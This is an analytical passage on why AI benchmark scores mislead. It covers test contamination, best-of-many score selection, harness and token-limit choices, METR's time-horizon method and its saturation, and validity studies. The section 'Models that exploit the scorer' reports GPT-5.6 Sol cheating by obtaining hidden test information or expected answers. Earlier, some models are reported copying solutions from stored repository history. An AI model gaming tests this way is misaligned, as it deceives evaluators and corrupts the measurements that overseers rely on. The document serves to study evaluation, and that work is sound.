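This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but much weaker evidence of how far their scores were inflated. A model may remember a repair it could have worked out anyway, or may have learned something from a repair it fails to recall. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and concludes that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark. That conclusion is plausible, and the 31 tasks support it, but the audit did not measure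 how many points exposure added.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer couldn't have seen. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges. Epoch kept some of the solutions and part of Tier 4 to itself, which makes this comparison possible.

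Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, which is the pattern that contamination would produce. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had (25%) than on those OpenAI had never received (55%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the comparison can't rule out moderate contamination. Epoch had withheld only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

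Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored history of changes. A similar case on FrontierMath is harder to judge. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, as a mathematician would, so the solution was legitimate, but the problem was easier than its author intended.

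Test builders can reduce leaks by keeping questions private, protecting published files with a password, or adding a distinctive string of text that developers can use to filter the questions out of their training data. SWE-bench Pro had less contamination than its predecessor. OpenAI's probe found only a few milder cases, and no model could recite a complete repair. But SWE-bench Pro also had faulty tests, which keeping the answers private would not have fixed.

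### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also inflate its score on a sound test by taking it many times. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the site's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

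Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only one score. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

Picking the highest of several versions' scores biases the result upward even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck, and the highest score probably belongs to a version that was lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

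LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score exploits that noise. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

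LMArena makes a better argument in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which is that the bias fades because people keep voting after a model's release. If a version was rated 20 points too high after its first 2,000 votes, and the next 18,000 votes were free of bias, the average error would fall to 2 points. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested much larger gains, but their paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how many votes each version gets and how much the versions differ, and LMArena objects that the original simulation used an arbitrary value for that difference.

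Fresh votes remove the advantage that came from luck, but if the versions really differ, the developer has still learned which one Arena's visitors like best, and that advantage lasts. LMArena considers this a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how closely the visitors' tastes match what other users need. The software developer Simon Willison objected that hiding the rejected versions' scores rewards developers for gaming the ranking and deprives everyone else of information about how good those developers' models usually are.

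Several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. But it also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. This would remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but it would not reveal the rejected versions' scores, which Singh and colleagues want the site to publish permanently.

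Developers can make the same kind of selection in private on any benchmark. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's reported rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A FrontierMath score for one of Anthropic's models went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw this as "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, while developers are settling the model version, the harness and the grading. A record of every run would show which explanation is right, but developers rarely publish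 one.

### Models that exploit the scorer

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the test. METR measures time horizons with a set of over 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The result changed enormously depending on how METR counted these attempts.

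| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the tester excludes the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so this task may be well beyond the model's horizon or well within it, depending on how the tester treats cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around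 71 hours is so wide.

None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR's usual method is reasonable for someone who wants usable software, because a program that only appears to work is worth little. To find out what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, METR would have needed attempts at the same tasks without cheating, for example after closing the loopholes. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

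METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the test METR designed for this purpose contributed little to it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report, and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

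### How the harness changes the score

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses that differed mainly in which earlier information they kept available to the model.

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which appeared shortly before Astra, reports that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. Private reasoning is the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest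 messages.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers to its customers. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it becomes too long, so the model keeps the gist of what it has learned. Turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth.

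For Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
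| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Even the lowest adapter score was 34 points above the highest score with the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper because the model didn't have to keep rediscovering the rules. The scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not just the share of games it finishes.

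ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare models. Every model gets the information it needs to solve each game and has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also thinks that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. If developers could use their own software, part of the score might reflect how much engineering they had put into this one test.

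OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product let them keep it. On this view, deleting the reasoning mostly tests how well a model copes with a restriction that its users never impose. Engineering for one test is a reasonable worry in general, but less so here, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain nothing specific to ARC's games. The standard harness isn't perfectly neutral either, because under the same rules a model that writes thorough notes will lose less than one that relies on its private reasoning.

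The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do, because the adapter didn't tell the model how to play the games and customers can turn on the same features. But 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models that have only taken the test with the standard harness. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits making this mistake. The two standard-harness scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, still show a very large improvement.

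A better harness can also reveal abilities in a model that is already on sale. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but cleared every level with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia. The first score had greatly understated what the model could do. A score from a simple harness is therefore best read as a minimum, especially in tests of whether a model could do something dangerous.

### Token limits and repeated attempts

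The tester also has to decide when to stop a model. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. Once a model has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. If it reaches the limit without answering, it gets no credit, even if it was close to a solution. The score therefore measures what a model can solve within that budget. A larger budget may raise the score, though at some point answers would cost too much for the result to matter to most users.

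Letting a model try again raises the score too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but the two sets of six differed. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives eight problems, or 17%. If the model had the same independent chance of solving every problem, two runs should have solved about 11. The gain was smaller because some problems are much easier for the model than others, so it tended to solve the same ones again. A tester therefore can't work out the benefit of extra attempts from a single average score.

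Developers don't always disclose these choices. OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for each of its earlier models, o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and the other of 25% or more. In the forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter reported that o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's own test. The commenter did not know what produced the higher scores, but suggested extra computing power, tools, a different harness or a majority vote among many answers. As far as the commenter knew, no member of the public could get the model to perform that well.

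## Why long and open-ended work is hard to test

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far set a self-contained problem and check the final answer. Work that takes a person days is harder to test because someone has to do the same work for comparison, and often no program can mark the result right or wrong.

The best-known attempt to measure longer work is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by a model with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

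### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays programmers to do the tasks and records how long they take, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest tasks, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, take seconds. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and the hardest tasks take about 30.

METR then runs the model on the same tasks and works out how often it succeeds at each. Finally, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates, using the logarithm of the human time:

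*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The slope, *β*, describes how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from five minutes to ten minutes counts as much as going from five hours to ten hours.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so *β* is ln 4 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. The curve then gives these chances of success:

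| Time the task takes people | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The odds of success fall gradually, by a third with each doubling of the task's length. If each doubling cut them by three quarters instead, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 145 minutes. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds. Nobody should take that figure literally, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of nearly five hours can do five hours of work unsupervised.

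A model with a gentle slope may still be consistent on each task. It may solve some five-hour tasks every time and others never, because the time people need is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for the model. A user who knew which tasks it always solved could rely on it for those. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives an example from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with the model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for the hours of work involved. The note's author did not know why.

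The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter time horizon. Suppose a test has equal numbers of one-minute, ten-minute and 100-minute tasks, and a model passes 90%, 80% and 60% of them. A plain logistic fit gives it a 50% horizon of about 290 minutes. A second model that passes all the one-minute tasks and matches the first on the rest gets a 50% horizon of only about 150 minutes, because the extra successes on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner. The 80% horizon is longer for the second model, at about 20 minutes compared with 9. Both 50% horizons are longer than the longest task in the test, so there are no results at those lengths to constrain the curve.

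A time horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR's figures come mostly from software and research tasks. Using the same method in other fields, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by sight, partly because the models' perception was poor. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only three to eight minutes for clicking through programs on a screen. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

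### What happens when a model passes the longest tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimates for the best models become extremely uncertain instead of bunching together near a ceiling. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's horizon by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its suite, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve each time. Suppose a model fails only two of 31 long tasks. About 13% of random redraws of those 31 leave out both failures. The model then has no failures on long tasks, so the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest one. This happens often enough that it can raise the upper limit of a 95% interval. If the model had failed six of the 31, only about 0.1% of redraws would leave out every failure, too few to affect that limit.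 METR's actual procedure also redraws groups of related tasks and individual attempts, but the problem is the same.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new suite helped measure Claude Opus 4.5 but was too easy to measure the next Opus model well.

| Model and suite | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
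|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged suite | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged suite | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as about 14 and a half hours, to roughly eight or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

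The lower limit is more useful because it rests on tasks that the model completed. It is safe to say that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of several hours. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. The 80% horizon should stay measurable for longer because it falls among shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI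 are Wrong* puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview. But METR calculates it from the same fitted curve, so errors in the curve's slope affect it too.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these are hard to time because few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for several weeks. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged suite and used estimates for the other 26. Estimates are a reasonable substitute, but their errors carry over directly into the result. If the estimated times for the long tasks were all twice the true times, a horizon in that range would be about twice as long as it should be, and adding more tasks with the same error wouldn't help. The true times also depend on who does the work. Naam notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer takes.

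The choice of tasks affects the trend as well. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make progress look faster, so the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR found that its move to new testing software explained a relatively small share of the changes. It concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

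METR says in its note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might do in a year or two. This is sensible for a test that has to stay useful, but it also means that developers' expectations about AI influence which long tasks are included. A five-hour task that looks hopeless for any model is less likely to be included than one that looks nearly possible.

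### Why tests favour work that a program can mark

A more basic limitation of METR's tasks is that a program marks all of them, which longer tasks alone wouldn't change. The practical reason is that expert marking would take too long. With six attempts at each of 228 tasks, an expert who spent an hour marking each attempt would need 1,368 hours for a single model, or about eight months of full-time work.

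For a program to do the marking, the test builder has to decide in advance what counts as success. This is easy for the trading tool, because a program can time the new version and check that it still gives the same results. It is hard for a task like choosing which research project to start next, because there may be several good choices and nobody may know for a year which was best. Even when a task has a checkable result, its author usually has to specify the format of the answer and remove ambiguities so that the scorer doesn't reject good work. In many jobs, deciding exactly what to deliver is a large part of the work, but in these tests the author has done it before the model starts.

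Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which reduces the need for value judgements. None involves working or competing with other autonomous agents, few require efficient use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that real tasks connect to other tasks, that goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

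Long and open-ended work is hard to train models on for the same reason it is hard to test. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, so the developer needs a way to decide which attempts to reward. This is much easier in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in work where success is vaguely defined or takes months to appear. Models are therefore likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. A benchmark made of these tasks may measure progress on them accurately but make progress on other work look greater than it is.

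Witkin concludes that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, and that it is hard to say whether they show anything of substance. The second claim goes too far. Going from ten-minute programming tasks to five-hour ones is a large improvement in programming ability, even if the tasks are tidy. The trend could also carry over to messier work. If horizons on messy tasks were always a tenth of those on tidy ones, performance on messy work would lag by about 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at one doubling every 131 days, but improve at the same rate. That argument fails if the gap is growing, as Naam argues it is on research tasks inside AI companies.

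### Measuring how much a model improves something

An automatic scorer can grade some open-ended work by measuring the size of an improvement instead of checking for one right answer. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants can change the training method however they like, and they are ranked by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that over about two years, 82 recorded improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

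METR used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI model would achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. If a model gains 1% after spending $1,000 and then stops improving, people would need $2,500 to match it and would do better with any larger budget, so the model's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

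Six models each started from a highly optimised version and worked alone, with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many weren't very original.

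The result is more informative than a pass or a fail because it includes the cost and gives credit for partial progress. It also avoids some of the problems with long tasks, since a better model can keep going. But METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, so the cost of one successful idea is hard to reconstruct. The starting point also matters, because finding another 1% after 33-fold gains is a different task from finding it at the beginning. The method also needs a numerical goal, which excludes much research.

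### METR's tests of judgement

By autumn 2026, METR was adding tasks that require judgement. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. The five tasks included a version of the speedrun with a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments that already had quality ratings.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Some capabilities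 were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers then scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR employees did not consider any of them useful. The task is a good test of research judgement because the scorers do the same work themselves and would benefit from a good design. It also has no answer key for a model to find.

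However, a result of zero gives little idea of how far the models were from success, especially if the staff judged only a few proposals. If they judged ten, a model whose proposals were useful a quarter of the time would still have had about a 6% chance of producing no useful ones. The test also can't rank the models if they all score zero.

Grades are more informative here than a count of successes. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. That is a clear improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful. The bar may be lower than "METR would want to use this", or the two findings may cover different sets of models. In either case, citing only the lack of useful evaluations would understate the models'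 ability, while citing only "above the bar" would overstate it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such scores are hard to check because experts who rate the same arguments disagree. Suppose two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the disagreement comes from random error in both sets of ratings, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with either expert. A model that reached 0.6 would agree with one expert better than the other expert does, yet still fall short of perfect judgement. Averaging many experts' ratings removes much of the random error, but not a bias that the experts share. A model could also score well by learning which conclusions these experts like, without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

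Human judgement makes it possible to test more kinds of work, but the results are harder to compare over time. If METR's staff see better proposals every year, their idea of a useful one may change. They could reduce this problem by mixing old proposals with new ones and scoring them without knowing which model wrote which. Even then, each round would take many hours of expert time and produce far fewer results than an automatic test. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

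### Unsolved problems as tests

Another way to test difficult, open-ended work is to give models problems that nobody has solved. A model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. A correct solution also has value outside the test, since a proof of an open conjecture, for example, is new mathematics.

In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A commentator's newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but the example illustrates how a computer can check work that no person could feasibly read line by line. People still have to check that the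 formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

Answers to unsolved problems are less likely to leak than answers to ordinary questions, but an old paper may already contain most of a solution, as apparently happened with one FrontierMath problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. People may also have contributed important ideas to a model's solution, as the joint credit for the Riemann proof suggests. To work out what the model could do alone, a tester would need a record of who suggested what.

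The larger problem is that each question can be used only once. After someone publishes a solution, later models can learn from it, so a developer can't use the same problem to compare this year's model with next year's. Testers can compare current models if all of them attempt the problem before anyone publishes a solution, but they can't build up the long series of comparable results that made the time horizon popular.

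The difficulty of unsolved math problems is hard to measure because there is no human baseline. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute, since thousands of mathematicians may have tried one problem and only three people another. If one model solves five open problems and its successor solves eight, the successor may be better, or it may have had easier problems, more attempts or more computing power. Failure to prove a conjecture is even harder to interpret, because the conjecture may be false.

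Developers also tend to announce successes, and a list of solved problems means little without the number attempted. Solving 10 of 20 problems chosen in advance would be very impressive, while solving 10 of 5,000 would still be valuable to mathematicians but would mean that the model would probably fail on a new problem.

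## Why high scores do not guarantee results in real work

A benchmark with sound questions, no leaked answers and many long tasks may still measure the wrong thing (poor construct validity) or predict little about how a model will do in real work (poor external validity).

BBQ, the test of social bias, appears to have a construct-validity problem. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something. Often the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks one of them anyway may be relying on a stereotype. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ-accuracy, the share of these questions that a model gets right, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. This makes sense because noticing whether a passage answers a question is largely a matter of careful reading. Developers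 of commercial models often report no other bias benchmark, so their published results may contain little evidence about bias.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different things. Safety benchmarks in the same group often produced rankings that were only weakly similar. Among capability benchmarks, rankings from "reasoning" tests matched those from "knowledge" tests about as well as they matched each other. This second result is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because the models ranged from tiny to enormous and large models beat small ones at almost everything. That difference in size could produce similar rankings even if the tests measured different things.

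*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far of whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. It uses AIME, an American school mathematics competition, as a simple example of external validity. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it does on similar problems with large numbers, where language models have struggled.

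### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored the ability being measured.

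| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is measuring | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when papers gave a definition, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 12% of test builders relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part.

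The review recommends that test builders do eight things: define the ability they want to test, isolate it from other abilities, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use proper statistics, study the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to. Isolating an ability can be hard. For example, about a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model may fail a reasoning question because it got the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and letting the model try again.

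A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, they consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want a better argument from anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

The counts describe only what papers report, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. The counts are also approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

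Fewer than a third of the benchmarks include any comparison to a more realistic setting, so evidence about whether their results hold outside the test has to come mostly from studies of people at work. More of these studies cover software development than any other field.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made programmers faster at their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

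The study measured how long each task took. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting one job into three couldn't make AI appear to help.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

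Benchmarks and laboratory experiments had given good reasons for this optimism. In one earlier experiment, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a simple web server. But that task was self-contained and probably similar to a lot of training data, and the programmers could see the automatic tests for it. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects they already knew very well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including some that were specific to this setting. They warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help the same developers.

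METR (2026) tried to repeat the study with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

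Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each, which saves 24% of the total time. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, it measures no saving. METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the benefit, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Time was also harder to record when developers used agents, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

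METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and a return to fixed tasks that every participant must do. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding the tasks AI does best, but would bring back some of the artificiality that the original trial was designed to avoid.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Observational studies don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. The difficulty is working out what would have happened without it.

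*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The chief chose to measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they are merged. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

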